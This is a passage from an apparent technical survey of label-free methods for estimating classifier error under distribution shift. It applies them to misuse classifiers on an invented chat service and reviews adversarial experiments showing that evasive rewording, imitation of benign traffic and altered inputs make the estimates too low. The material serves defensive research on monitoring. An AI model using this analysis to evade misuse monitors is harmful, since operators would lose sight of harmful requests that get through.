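Garg and colleagues prove that it does in a simple model with two features. A reliable feature always indicates the correct label, with varying strength, and an unreliable feature usually agrees with the label. The classifier relies on both. Suppose the strength of the reliable feature is spread evenly from 1 to 11, and the classifier adds 5 when the unreliable feature agrees with the label and subtracts 5 when it doesn't. The classifier is wrong when the total is negative, and its confidence grows with the total's distance from zero.

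The classifier then errs on misleading inputs with strengths from 1 to 5, which are 40% of them. ATC's threshold corresponds to a total of 2 in either direction, because strengths from 3 to 7 also make up 40%. ATC counts the correct answers from 5 to 7 as errors, but it misses an equal share of confident errors from 1 to 3, so its estimate is right. If misleading inputs grow from 10% to 50% of traffic, the true error rises from 4% to 20%, and ATC correctly reports 20%.

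In a misuse setting, the reliable feature could be the content of a request and the unreliable one its wording. ATC would then handle a simple switch to misleading wording. But people who keep only the requests that get through also remove those with strengths above 5. Every remaining request in misleading wording is an error, and ATC counts only the half with strengths from 3 to 5. If people choose requests that pass comfortably, with strengths from 1 to 3, ATC counts none of the errors. Garg and colleagues also note that shrinking the range of the reliable feature makes ATC overestimate accuracy.

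In the invented service, the threshold falls among the flagged conversations, which have the lowest confidence, so the 135 misses add nothing to the estimate. If the operator applied ATC to passed conversations alone, the threshold would probably fall among those in phrasing B, and the estimate would rise from 20 misses to about 25 as the number of passed conversations in phrasing B grew.

Xie and colleagues estimate accuracy from gradients, which show how a training step would change the classifier. They label each target input with the classifier's own answer if its confidence is high enough, and at random otherwise. Then they measure how much one training step on these labels would change the last layer's weights, and treat a large change as a sign of low accuracy. When the classifier is confident but wrong, the wrong answer becomes the label, so the input adds very little to the measured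 change.

*Confidence optimal transport* also uses the mix of labels in the source data. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) describes it as matching the classifier's outputs on target data with source labels so that the average mismatch is as small as possible. If the mismatch between an output and a label is 1 minus the probability that the output gives to the label, this average is the estimated error.

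Suppose half the source labels are harmful, and the classifier gives four target inputs harm scores of 90%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 12.5%. Optimal transport has to match two of the four inputs with a harmful label, so it matches the two with the highest scores, 90% and 20%. Those matches count as errors of 0.1 and 0.8, and the estimate rises to 27.5%.

This is an advantage when evasion reduces the number of flags and prevalence stays the same. If misuse declines, however, the method counts the decline as errors. It does not help the invented service either. Even if the operator knows that 200 conversations are harmful, the estimate hardly changes, because the method can match all 200 harmful labels to the 1,063 flagged conversations, although 998 of those are innocent.

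### Agreement between models

A second model offers a check that does not rely on the first model's confidence. Garg and colleagues describe a method called *generalized disagreement equality*, which trains two models on the same data with different random choices and uses their rate of disagreement on target data as the estimated error:

estimated error = share of target inputs on which f(x) ≠ f′(x).

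With two classes, the two models disagree exactly when only one of them is wrong. If each has error rate e and both are wrong on a share b of inputs, they disagree on a share 2(e − b). This equals e only if b is half of e, so using the disagreement rate to estimate the error rate assumes that the models share half their errors.

Adaptive users see only the deployed model's decisions, so they select requests that it misses. The second model reveals a miss only if it classifies that request correctly. The table shows three possibilities for the 200 harmful requests in the running example. In the last two, the models' errors are independent within each phrasing.

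| | First week | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by the deployed model | 20 | about 135 |
| Disagreements if the second model always gives the same answer | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreements if it has the same catch rate for each phrasing | about 13 | about 50 |
| Disagreements if it catches 98% of both phrasings | about 23 | about 134 |

Models trained on the same data probably fall somewhere between the first two possibilities. If the deployed model misses phrasing B because the training data contained few examples of it, the second model may miss it too, since it learned from the same data and different random choices don't add examples.

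A second model with different weaknesses could expose the evasion if users cannot learn from its decisions. But an operator with a model that caught 98% of phrasing B would want to deploy it, and users would then start adapting to that model too.

Disagreements on benign traffic add noise. If each model wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations and half of these errors coincide, the models disagree on about 1,000 benign conversations a week. That count normally varies by about 30 at random, so an increase from 13 to 50 disagreements on harmful requests would be hard to notice. An increase from 23 to 134 would be easier to see.

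### Bounding the error with a hostile critic

Rosenfeld and Garg train the second model to disagree. Their aim is an upper bound on the target error, which is often more useful than an estimate that may be too low. The derivation starts with the *disagreement discrepancy* between two classifiers h and h′, which is their rate of disagreement on target data minus their rate of disagreement on source data:

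Δ(h, h′) = ε<sub>T</sub>(h, h′) − ε<sub>S</sub>(h, h′).

Let y* be the true labelling, a function that gives the correct label for every input. A classifier's error rate is its rate of disagreement with y*, so by definition

target error = source error + Δ(h, y*).

This is exact but not yet useful, because computing Δ(h, y*) requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a *critic*, a classifier h′ trained to agree with h on source data and disagree with it on target data. With two classes, the training is simple: the critic learns the classifier's own answers on source inputs and the opposite answers on target inputs. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling, then

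target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, h′).

The operator can measure both terms on the right only from samples, so the final step adds a margin for sampling error. With n<sub>S</sub> source examples and n<sub>T</sub> target examples held out from the critic's training, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

target error ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(h, h′) + √[(n<sub>S</sub> + 4n<sub>T</sub>) · ln(1/δ) / (2n<sub>S</sub>n<sub>T</sub>)].

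The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. The factor of 4 appears because each source example counts in both the source error and the discrepancy, so its contribution has twice the range of a target example's.

For example, suppose a hospital uses a medical-scan classifier that was trained on scans from other hospitals. The hospital has 10,000 labelled scans from those hospitals and 10,000 unlabelled scans of its own. The classifier is wrong on 8% of the labelled scans. The critic disagrees with the classifier on 3% of the labelled scans and 15% of the unlabelled ones, a discrepancy of 12 percentage points. With δ = 1%, the sampling margin is 3.4 points, and the bound is 8% + 12% + 3.4% = 23.4%.

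If the true error on the new scans is 17%, the true labelling has a discrepancy of 17 − 8 = 9 points. The critic's 12 points exceed this, so the bound holds. If the true error is 30%, the true labelling has a discrepancy of 22 points, so the bound is too low. The hospital would see the same figures in both cases.

### The assumption about the critic

The bound therefore depends on the assumption that the critic's disagreement discrepancy with the classifier is at least as large as that of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg note that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, explain that whether it holds depends on the range of functions the critic can represent, the loss used to train it, and how well the training works. They prove that with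 more than two classes, earlier losses can fail to find the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data, which makes the bound deceptively low. With two classes, the earlier losses are equivalent to the one they propose and do not have this flaw.

The range of functions is harder to choose. If the critic could be any function, the true labelling would be one of the candidates, and the best critic would always do at least as well. But such a critic could disagree with the classifier on every input that is more common in the target data than in the source data. For text, where nearly every conversation is new, it could reach a discrepancy close to 100%, making the bound uninformative. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use linear critics that read only the classifier's internal features or its final scores. This restriction makes the bound informative, but the true labelling may no longer be one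 of the candidates.

Their defence is that the target data and the true labels are "not chosen adversarially" with respect to the classifier. The true labels could in principle be the opposite of the classifier's answers on every target input, but they remark that if this happened in practice, we would see test accuracies of exactly 0%. They also appeal to simplicity. If all reasonably simple labellings that fit the source data imply a low error on the target data, then a low error is more likely than a very complicated true labelling. They cite earlier work suggesting that simple functions of a network's existing features can remain accurate under large shifts.

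This argument is reasonable for natural shifts. To break the bound, a shift would have to concentrate inputs where the classifier makes errors that no simple critic can reproduce. A new scanner, for example, changes contrast and resolution for reasons unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. Some of these changes will cause errors, but it would be quite a coincidence if those errors were precisely the ones the critic cannot reproduce. The bound held for nearly all the natural shifts that Rosenfeld and Garg tested, apart from those involving one family of training methods.

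This premise no longer holds when users adapt. They usually cannot change what counts as harmful, so the true labelling may stay fixed, but they choose inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Each successful evasion increases the discrepancy of the true labelling, even if the users don't know that a critic exists. The critic's discrepancy keeps pace only if the critic can separate the new misses from ordinary traffic. Marchant and colleagues found that deliberately altered images made the bound increasingly too low, although their attack also took the critic into account.

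On natural shifts, Rosenfeld and Garg found their bound less reliable for classifiers trained with domain-adversarial methods, which make the internal features of source and target data look alike. A critic with a large discrepancy can be used to detect target data by guessing "target" whenever it disagrees with the classifier. If source and target inputs are equally common, the guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, or 56% for a discrepancy of 12 points. If no detector using those features can be right more than 51% of the time, no critic using them can have a discrepancy above 2 points, whatever the true error is. Harmful requests that imitate benign ones could likewise keep the discrepancy small when the error is large, without any change to the classifier.

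In the invented service's earlier case, where misuse nearly triples but the number of flags stays the same, additional misses raise the true error from 1.02% to 1.38%. Suppose these misses have the same scores as ordinary benign conversations, and the scores of flagged conversations are distributed as before. A critic that takes only the scores as input then gets the same distribution in both weeks, so its discrepancy is zero. Without the sampling margin, the bound stays at 1.02%, which is too low.

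With 10,000 labelled conversations and a week's traffic, the sampling margin is about 3.1 percentage points. Adding this margin raises the bound to 4.1%. The bound then holds again, but it would also hold if the classifier missed every harmful conversation. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take more than 9 million labelled conversations, however much unlabelled traffic the operator had. The bound also covers only the overall error, and to bound the miss rate in the same way, the operator would need to know which target inputs are harmful.

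### Overlap and labels that change

Later work tightens the bound by adding an assumption that imitation would violate. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) note that where source and target inputs overlap, the critic has to both agree and disagree with the classifier on similar inputs. They train another model to tell source from target inputs, and give less weight to the critic's disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. This makes the critic less pessimistic, but they assume that within the overlap, the classifier errs no more often on target data than on source data.

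That is plausible for natural shifts, since the classifier had plenty of labelled examples in the overlap. Evaders who present their requests as crime fiction, as in the earlier example, place those requests directly in the overlap and raise the error rate there.

All these versions also assume a single correct label for each input, in both datasets. Mishra and Liu also derive a more general bound, which adds a term λ for cases where this assumption fails. This term is the lowest total of source error and target error that any one classifier of the chosen type can achieve. Suppose a question about locks comes from burglars 10% of the time in the source data and 60% of the time in the target data. For that question, always answering "benign" gives errors of 10% and 60%, and always answering "harmful" gives 90% and 40%. The lower total, 70 percentage points, is λ restricted to this question.

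Mishra and Liu set λ to zero in practice, because computing it requires target labels. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the source-error term from the general bound by changing the training objective, but the resulting bound still contains λ. The new objective requires that any alternative labelling that fits the source labels well also agrees closely with the classifier on target data. The operator can check this with labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

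## Benchmarks on natural shifts

All the estimators described so far depend on assumptions that an operator cannot check without target labels. Researchers therefore test the estimators on datasets that have target labels, which they hide from the estimator and use only to score its estimate. Almost all of these tests use natural shifts. Some add synthetic changes such as fog or blur, which, like the change to a new hospital, are not a response to the classifier.

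### From a shift to a data point

In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg tested their critic bound and four older estimators on 11 image datasets. The table lists the main kinds of shift.

| What changes | Source data | Target data |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Tumour images from three hospitals | The same task at two other hospitals |
| Time | Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2013 to 2016 and 2016 to 2018 |
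| Subpopulation | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Style | Real images | Paintings, sketches and clip art |
| Origin | Computer-generated images of objects | Real images of the same kinds of object |
| Image quality | Clean photographs | Photographs with added frost, fog, blur or pixelation |
| Collection | An established photo dataset | A later attempt to replicate it |

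The year before, Garg and colleagues had also included text, in the form of Amazon reviews and online comments.

A shift becomes a data point in three steps:

1. The researchers train a classifier on labelled source data and set some of those data aside.
2. The estimator receives the classifier, the data set aside and the target inputs, and returns an estimated error.
3. The researchers calculate the true error from the target labels and compare the two figures.

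Suppose the true errors on three target datasets are 10%, 20% and 40%, and the estimates are 12%, 18% and 28%. The estimates are off by 2, 2 and 12 percentage points, so their mean absolute error is 5.3 points. *Coverage*, the share of tested shifts on which the true error did not exceed the estimate, is one in three. In the two failures, the estimator underestimated the error by an average of 7 points.

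The sample in such a study consists of shifts rather than images, and it is fairly small. Rosenfeld and Garg used one training method that learned from source data alone and four that also used unlabelled target data. Their percentages are consistent with a total of 30 shifts, which would give 90 points for the three methods that are not domain-adversarial and 60 for the two that are. These points are not independent, because the same shifts appear under every training method and four of the 11 datasets come from one photo collection, ImageNet. A target dataset of 68 images counts as much as one with thousands.

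### The 2023 comparison

These results are without domain-adversarial training, and errors are in percentage points. The critic's input was either the classifier's final scores (its logits) or its full internal features.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Coverage | Average overstatement of accuracy in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16.7% | 12.2 |
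| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.5 |
| Critic bound, final scores | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Critic bound, full features | 28.1 | 100% | no failures |
| Critic bound, final scores, no sampling margin | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |

The older methods' error estimates were closer on average but usually too low. ATC's estimates were too low on 70% of shifts, whereas about half would be expected if its errors were random. The critic bound on the final scores appears to have failed on only one point out of 90, but its average error was more than twice as large.

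The older methods also underestimated error by more as the true error grew. An estimator whose estimate reflects only half of any increase in error would show this pattern. Its estimate would be 5 points too low after a 10-point increase and 20 points too low after a 40-point increase.

Part of the critic bound's coverage comes from the sampling margin. For a target dataset of 68 images, the margin is at least 18 points, which makes the bound hard to violate. Without the margin, the bound on the final scores failed on about a quarter of shifts. The margin shrinks as samples grow, so it is unclear whether coverage would stay as high with much more data.

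Rosenfeld and Garg later used the target labels to check the bound's main assumption. Among shifts with at least 500 target images, they were practically certain that the assumption held for 26% when using the final scores and 56% when using the full features. The check was inconclusive for the other shifts. This is a weaker result than the coverage figures suggest, but it does not show that the assumption ever failed.

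Averages over all shifts also hide large differences between types of shift. Garg and colleagues found that ATC's mean absolute error was 0.8 points on natural shifts of ImageNet, 1.6 on Amazon reviews, 2.7 on satellite images and 7.1 on online comments, which the classifier labels as toxic or not. The toxicity task is the closest of their tests to misuse detection, and ATC's error was much higher there than on Amazon reviews, the other text task.

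ATC was even less accurate when the target data contained subpopulations absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog. On four datasets built to test this kind of shift, its estimates were off by between 6.6 and 18.3 points with new subpopulations, compared with between 4.2 and 10.3 points when the subpopulations stayed the same and only the image quality or the collection changed. A new phrasing of a harmful request is also an unfamiliar subpopulation of a familiar class. The benchmark makers did not pick subpopulations for the errors they would cause, so people who look for phrasings that get past the classifier would probably create a harder case.

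### Classifiers trained to make source and target look alike

The critic bound did much worse on classifiers trained with the two domain-adversarial methods. These methods are meant to improve accuracy, on the theory that a classifier should transfer better if it represents source and target data similarly.

With these classifiers, coverage of the bound on the final scores fell from 98.9% to 75%, or about 45 of 60 cases. Where the bound failed, it overstated accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted the problem, reasoning that a critic that cannot tell source from target cannot reach a large discrepancy. Without the sampling margin, coverage was 42%.

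These results are evidence that the bound can fail in this way on real images, without an attack on the classifier or the critic. They are useful because an adversary could also keep the discrepancy small by imitating benign traffic.

The comparison with imitation is limited, and some of the differences make imitation look worse. Domain-adversarial training changes the features, while imitators change the inputs to a fixed classifier. The training is also meant to reduce errors, so a large error is an unwanted side effect. Imitators keep whatever causes errors, and can continue for as long as the classifier is in use.

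Operators also know how they trained their classifier, so they can avoid domain-adversarial methods or use a more cautious bound, such as the one on the full features, which still held in all 60 cases with an average error of 19.2 points. But they usually don't know how well their users imitate benign traffic. The 60 cases don't show that full features solve the problem of imitation, because nobody in that experiment chose inputs to match those features.

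### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has made the estimates more accurate on several kinds of data. With one exception, its tests have not included an adversary.

Two papers refine the critic bound and test it on much the same image benchmarks. Marchant and colleagues found that their training loss produced a larger disagreement discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested, which makes the bound more cautious. They also included a test on deliberately altered images, an exception to the natural shifts in the other benchmarks. Mishra and Liu report bounds that are tighter than the original on several real datasets and still have reliable coverage. To support their assumption that errors do not increase where source and target overlap, they used randomly generated datasets, in which the difference in error stayed close to zero. Unlike an adversary who imitates source data,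 random generation has no tendency to put errors in the overlap.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, present MOVAL, a tool that calibrates confidence separately for each class and averages several confidence-based estimates. They tested it on six tasks in 6,572 settings. The classification tests used skin images from seven institutions that had not supplied the training data, and 190 corrupted versions of two photo datasets. For training, they had made some classes in the photo datasets much rarer than others. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over the three classification tasks.

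| Quantity estimated | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Catch rate | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |
| F1 score | 20.6 | 14.8 |

The accuracy estimates are good, but an operator screening for misuse needs to know the catch rate, and the error in that estimate is about five times as large. With an error of 15.8 points, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests could appear to catch 74%. Rare classes were difficult even without an adversary adapting to the classifier. When the target data contained only the two rarest classes of one photo dataset, separate calibration reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for most purposes.

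MOVAL also estimates how well models outline organs and lesions in medical scans. For brain lesions, Li and colleagues trained and validated a model on 88 cases from one MRI scanner and tested it on 565 cases from 12 others. Across their two 3D tasks, outlining brain lesions and outlining the prostate, MOVAL cut the error in the estimated F1 score from 16.1 to 7.7 points.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are acquired, and recommend using it when the population and the meaning of the labels stay the same. If the relationship between confidence and correctness changes substantially, they advise labelling a small sample of the target data. Successful evasion changes this relationship because it adds confident mistakes.

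The largest recent improvement comes from radar. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* used 71 hourly recordings of echoes from the sea off Yantai, China, made over three days in November 2022. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70. They grouped the tests by true error and gave every group equal weight, so many easy hours could not hide failures in rough seas.

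With two classes, target and no target, the older methods had a balanced error of 27 to 32 points, and their errors again grew with the true error. The paper's two new methods had errors of 3.8 and 2.2 points. With five classes, the new methods' errors rose to 9.5 and 6.2 points, compared with 31 to 38 for the older methods.

The new methods are closely related to confidence optimal transport, which did about as well as ATC on the image benchmarks of 2023. Their much larger advantage on radar is probably due largely to the setting. The researchers assume that the share of each class stays roughly constant and that changes in the sea cause the errors. These assumptions seem reasonable for buoys and passing cargo ships, but less so for harmful requests, which can become more or less common within days.

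An estimator can also fail badly on an unfamiliar kind of data without any adversary. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) studied classifiers that label each item in a network partly from its neighbours. Bahi estimated accuracy with both ATC and a measure of how often predictions changed under small disturbances, then used the lower estimate. After Bahi added noise to the features of a network of Amazon products, the estimated accuracy was 81%, but the true accuracy was 38%. Recalibrating the classifier to match this estimate raised its calibration error from 8.5 to 43.2 points. Bahi notes that researchers had designed and validated both methods mainly on images and text, where examples are independent of each other.

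Results on language are more mixed. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used large language models to predict the mistakes of four text classifiers on product reviews and potentially offensive posts. Across 15 domains, these predictions ranked the classifiers' accuracy better than measures of how far the data had drifted. The rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed a lot between domains and when the predicted mistakes matched the classifiers' real ones. An operator can use a correct ranking to decide where to look first, but not to estimate how many harmful requests get through.

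*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested estimates of how well language models solve altered mathematics problems. One set of problems changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic. A standard method that adjusts for observed differences overestimated performance on both sets, and by more when the logic had changed. The researchers then calculated worst-case performance assuming increasingly strong unobserved differences, and at some strength the result matched the true performance. The operator still has to judge which strength is plausible, which is difficult if users are deliberately hiding the relevant difference.

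### What good results justify

Good results on these benchmarks justify expecting similar accuracy on other shifts of the same kind. A hospital with a new scanner can reasonably rely on tests with many other scanners, especially if some resemble its own.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested whether a fixed safety margin carries over to new datasets. For each older method, they learned the margin from all but one of the datasets, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for every dataset. ATC came close to the intended coverage, achieving 94.4% with a 95% target and 97.8% with a 99% target. At the 95% target, its average error was the same as that of the critic bound on the final scores. But its failures at that target were serious, overstating accuracy by 8.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the critic bound.

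A correction learned from one type of shift works less well on another. Garg and colleagues used labelled examples of corruptions and re-collected images to correct the difference-of-confidences estimator, then applied it to new subpopulations. The correction reduced the estimator's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but uncorrected ATC had a lower error of 10.2 points.

Rosenfeld and Garg argue more generally that an older method's success in experiments suggests only that whatever condition it needs was met in those experiments. Anyone who uses the method elsewhere implicitly assumes that the condition will be met there too. They compare the question of when to trust such a method to David Hume's problem of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. They advise choosing methods whose conditions are simple enough for users to foresee failures, as Rosenfeld and Garg did for domain-adversarial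 training.

Recent papers state some of their conditions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, considers only covariate shift with an unchanged set of classes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that research on performance estimation has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from. Stating a condition helps only if the operator has some reason to think it holds.

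The breadth of the tests is itself a reason to expect an estimator to work on new natural shifts, and this is the best reply to Rosenfeld and Garg's argument. Hospitals, satellite images from different years, sketches and fog have little in common except that nobody chose them for the classifier's mistakes. An estimator that works on all of them is more likely to rely on something general, such as a tendency for unfamiliar inputs to lower a classifier's confidence, than to have succeeded by coincidence. The next natural shift will probably show the same tendency, even if nobody can say exactly why. The bad failure on Bahi's product network, a new kind of data, shows that this expectation can be wrong, but the other successes are still informative.

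This reply is convincing for natural shifts, but it assumes that shifts arise without regard to the classifier's errors. Suppose there are 100 ways to reword a harmful request. The classifier still catches 90 of them, and the estimated error correctly stays the same. Another 8 get through and raise the estimate, as they should. The last 2 get through without changing it. If people reworded requests at random, the estimator would be right 98% of the time.

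Users who keep only the rewordings that get through are left with 10, and the estimator is right about 8 of them. If the operator then retrains the classifier whenever the estimated error rises, those 8 stop working and only the 2 that the estimator misses remain in use. This can happen even if the users don't know the estimator exists, because they select for the classifier's errors and the operator's repairs remove the ones the estimator can detect.

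## Controlled experiments with inputs chosen to mislead

The 100 rewordings and the estimator that overlooks two of them are hypothetical. To find out whether real estimators have such gaps, researchers take a classifier and a method that estimates its error, search for inputs on which the estimate is wrong, and use the true labels to measure by how much. Most of this work uses images, which make it easy to limit the adversary's changes. If no pixel may change by more than one or two per cent of its range, the picture looks much the same to a person and keeps its correct label.

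### Altered images and the critic bound

The critic bound is the sum of the source error, the critic's disagreement discrepancy and a sampling margin. Rosenfeld and Garg defended it on the grounds that nobody had chosen the target data with the classifier in mind. Marchant and colleagues tested what happens when someone does choose the data that way.

The researchers altered target images to make the bound minus the true error as small as possible, and negative if they could. The source error does not depend on the target images and the margin depends only on their number, so the researchers tried to make the classifier mislabel more images while keeping the critic in agreement with it on those images. Each colour value could change by at most 4 steps out of 255, or 1.6% of its range. They tested with none, an eighth, a quarter and half of the target images altered. They also altered the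 critic's training images in the same way and updated the critic as they went, so that it could learn what altered images look like.

The experiment covered 17 combinations of source and target data from nine image datasets. Every classifier was trained only on source data, and the critics were linear functions of its final scores. Marchant and colleagues calculated the bound twice, with Rosenfeld and Garg's training loss (the original bound) and with a loss of their own (the improved bound). The table gives the results for two targets. One is CIFAR-10.1, a later replication of a well-known set of small photographs in ten classes. The other is a set of satellite images from 2013–15, for which the classifier was trained on earlier images.

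| Target data | Share altered | True error | Original bound | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| | 12.5% | 15.1% | 21.4% | 28.5% |
| | 25% | 21.9% | 18.7% | 24.1% |
| | 50% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 28.5% |
| Satellite images | 0% | 41.5% | 71.2% | 88.3% |
| | 12.5% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 87.8% |
| | 25% | 55.2% | 66.4% | 86.4% |
| | 50% | 68.6% | 67.2% | 90.7% |

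On CIFAR-10.1, the true error almost quadruples, while the original bound rises by less than a point and the improved bound ends at its starting value. With half the images altered, the original bound is 15.5 points too low and the improved bound is 7.2 points too low. The source error and the sampling margin together contribute 12 to 13 points to each bound. The original critic's discrepancy adds 7 or 8 points in every row. In the last row, it would have to be about 23 points for the bound to cover the true error.

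If the classifier's error on the unaltered half of CIFAR-10.1 stayed at 9.3%, it got about 62% of the altered images wrong. The same calculation for the satellite images gives 96%, close to the 100% error that Rosenfeld and Garg had associated with the worst case.

The original bound fails narrowly on the satellite images. The improved bound holds, but it started 47 points above the true error, and the adversary closed more than half of that gap. A guarantee that the classifier is wrong on at most 90.7% of images would not help anyone decide whether to keep using it.

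Across all 17 combinations, the number of failures rises with the share of altered images:

| Share altered | Original bound too low | Improved bound too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| 12.5% | 1 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| 25% | 6 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| 50% | 10 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

In seven of the improved bound's 12 successes at the 50% level, the bound was 100%, which cannot fail and gives no information about the classifier. It was already 100% in all seven cases before any images were altered, so there was no informative bound for the adversary to invalidate. In the other ten combinations, the bound was below 100%, and it was wrong in five of them.

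Marchant and colleagues write that their improved bound has the fewest failures at every level, but their own figures don't quite support this. Without any alterations, it failed on one dataset of everyday objects (44.2% against a true error of 46.5%) where the original bound held. This was a narrow miss in a single run and may well be chance.

### What a better critic repairs

The two bounds differ only in how the critic learns to disagree. If s is the critic's score for the classifier's answer, the losses on target images are

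original: log(1 + exp(s − average of the critic's other scores)),

improved: −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's answer.

Both versions use the same standard loss to train the critic to agree with the classifier on source images. When one kind of image occurs in both datasets, the critic cannot agree on the source copies and disagree on the target copies. The discrepancy is therefore largest when the critic disagrees on exactly the kinds that are more common in the target data. If one kind makes up 6% of source images and 9% of target images, disagreeing on it adds 6 points to the source disagreement and 9 to the target disagreement, which raises the discrepancy by 3 points.

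With ten classes, the original loss still leads the critic to agree. When the critic gives all ten classes equal scores, a small increase in s reduces the agreement loss at a rate of 9/10 for each source image but increases the disagreement loss at a rate of only 1/2 for each target image. The loss therefore favors disagreement only if this kind of image is at least 1.8 times as common in the target data as in the source data, and here it is 1.5 times as common. As a result, the discrepancy is 3 points smaller than it could be, and the bound is lower than it should be.

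A third loss, which Ginsberg and colleagues proposed in 2023 for detecting harmful shifts, has this problem more severely. With ten classes, a given kind of image must be nine times as common in the target data as in the source data before disagreement gives a lower loss than agreement. Bounds calculated with this loss were too low on five of the 17 combinations even on unaltered images.

The improved loss penalises only the probability that the critic assigns to the classifier's answer, so the critic can distribute the rest among the other classes in any way. Training then pushes the penalised probability below one half whenever an image is more common in the target data than in the source data. In the experiment, this loss gave the largest discrepancy of the three in 87.5% of cases with no altered images and in every case with half the images altered. This is a good result, particularly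 because the adversary used to produce the published figures targeted the improved critic rather than the original one.

Better training brings the critic closer to the best critic of its kind. But the bound requires the critic to match the true labels, and even the best critic that uses only scores will fail to do so if altered images produce the same scores as ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10.1, better training raised the bound by 9.3 points before the alterations and 8.3 points after them. The gain stayed about the same even though the adversary added 26 points of error.

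The same pattern appeared without an adversary in classifiers with domain-adversarial training. The original bound had done badly on these classifiers in the 2023 comparison, and the improved loss reduced the number of failures from 13 to 6.

A classifier that only sorts conversations into harmful and benign gets none of this improvement, because with two classes both rates in the calculation above are 1/2. Marchant and colleagues left the tumour images out of this experiment for that reason. The relevant failures for a misuse classifier are therefore those that remain after the repair.

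### How close this comes to misuse traffic

The adversary in this experiment had far more information than a chat service user seeking a harmful answer, who learns little more than whether a request was blocked. The adversary could inspect the classifier's internals, had the true label of every image, and took the critic's output into account.

The adversary was more restricted than real users in another respect, because it could change each image only slightly. A person can completely rewrite a request, split it over several messages or put it inside a story, and still be asking for the same thing. There is no agreed way to convert a change of 4 steps out of 255 into an amount of rewording, so the failure counts do not transfer to text in either direction.

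The researchers ran each combination only once, and they warn against reading much into individual pairs of datasets because several steps involve chance. The totals out of 17 are more reliable than the figures for CIFAR-10.1 or the satellite images.

The share of altered inputs also differs greatly. In the running example, the 164 people who use phrasing B after one week of copying send only 0.16% of all conversations. Even if the classifier missed every one of these, the resulting error would fall within the sampling margin.

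To learn about misses, the operator would have to apply the bound to a narrower part of the traffic where misuse is concentrated, but this also makes the bound easier to break. In phrasing B, 164 of 644 conversations are harmful, about a quarter. When that share of images was altered, the improved bound failed in 2 of 17 cases and the original in 6.

### Confidence that no longer tracks correctness

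An adversary can also distort the evidence that estimators use without changing the error rate. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, altered images so that a classifier became less confident where it was right and more confident where it was wrong. They allowed only alterations that kept the classifier's answer the same, so its accuracy did not change.

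To measure the damage, they ranked a classifier's answers by confidence, calculated the error among the most confident share, and averaged this error over every possible share. The average is low when confidence is informative, because most of the mistakes are then at the bottom of the ranking. The table gives this average for classifiers of ImageNet photographs when each colour value could change by at most 0.5% of its range. An adversary without access to a classifier's internals could query it for answers but had to compute the alterations on other models.

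| Classifier | Accuracy throughout | Original images | Adversary without access | Adversary with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 55.3% |
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 55.5% |
| Five ResNet50 models, averaged | 77.61% | 6.4% | 18.2% to 27.9% | 52.3% |

With full access, almost all of the 20% of answers that EfficientNetB0 was most confident in were wrong. This is close to the worst possible ranking, since only about 22% of all its answers were wrong.

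When the adversary had no access to the target model, the result depended on how closely the models it practised on resembled the target. ResNet50 did worst because the adversary practised on ten models of the same design. Averaging several models helped somewhat, especially against very small alterations. With full access and alterations limited to 0.05%, the figure fell from 26.9% for one ResNet50 to 13.4% for ten. An EfficientNetB0 trained on adversarial images did not do significantly better than the ordinary one, probably because that kind of training uses larger alterations that change the answer.

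These results show that small alterations to images can make confidence-based error estimates unreliable without changing any of the classifier's answers. The alterations can destroy the calibration that average confidence needs. They can also break the match between accuracy and the share of inputs above the confidence threshold, which average thresholded confidence needs. An operator who checked accuracy on a labelled sample of the altered images would find nothing wrong and might keep trusting the confidence scores.

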